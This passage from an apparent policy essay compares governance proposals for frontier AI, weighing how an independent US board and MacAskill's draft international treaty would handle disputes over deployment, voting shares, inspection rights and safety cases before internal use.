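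The board would still need someone to design the new tests, and the best-qualified people might belong to the team it doubted. The board might also come under political pressure. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Congress had set up the commission as an independent agency, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites it as another example to follow in appointing the board. If a president could replace the two skeptics in the same way, the project might approve the AI model without learning anything new about it.

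In MacAskill's international project, the team would work for the hired company, and the members would vote on when to deploy the model. The draft treaty does not define deployment. If it meant only release to customers, the company might be able to use the model for research before the members voted.

If it did cover internal use, the United States would need support from other members. For example, if Britain held 3 percent of the votes and opposed deployment, the United States and the other founders would together have 64 percent in favor and would need almost 3 percent more from newer members. Britain could not block the decision alone, but any four founders could block it if the members adopted the additional rule in MacAskill's summary.

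The US president could not dismiss Britain's experts, which would give Britain an advantage over the skeptics on an American board. Britain's AI Security Institute could judge the evidence independently of both the company and US officials. But the draft treaty does not give members a right to place inspectors in the company or read its training records, so the institute might see only what the company chose to provide.

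Britain could threaten to shut down the data centers, but this would stop the whole project over one disputed report, and the United States might not believe the threat. The members could also replace the company, since their organization would own the models. But they would need another two-thirds vote, and the researchers who understood the model would still work for the old company.

MacAskill's treaty could borrow the most useful rule from Hastings-Woodhouse's design and require the company to make a safety case before any internal use. It could also let each founder's experts see the training records and run their own tests. The British officials could then investigate their doubts before they had to vote.
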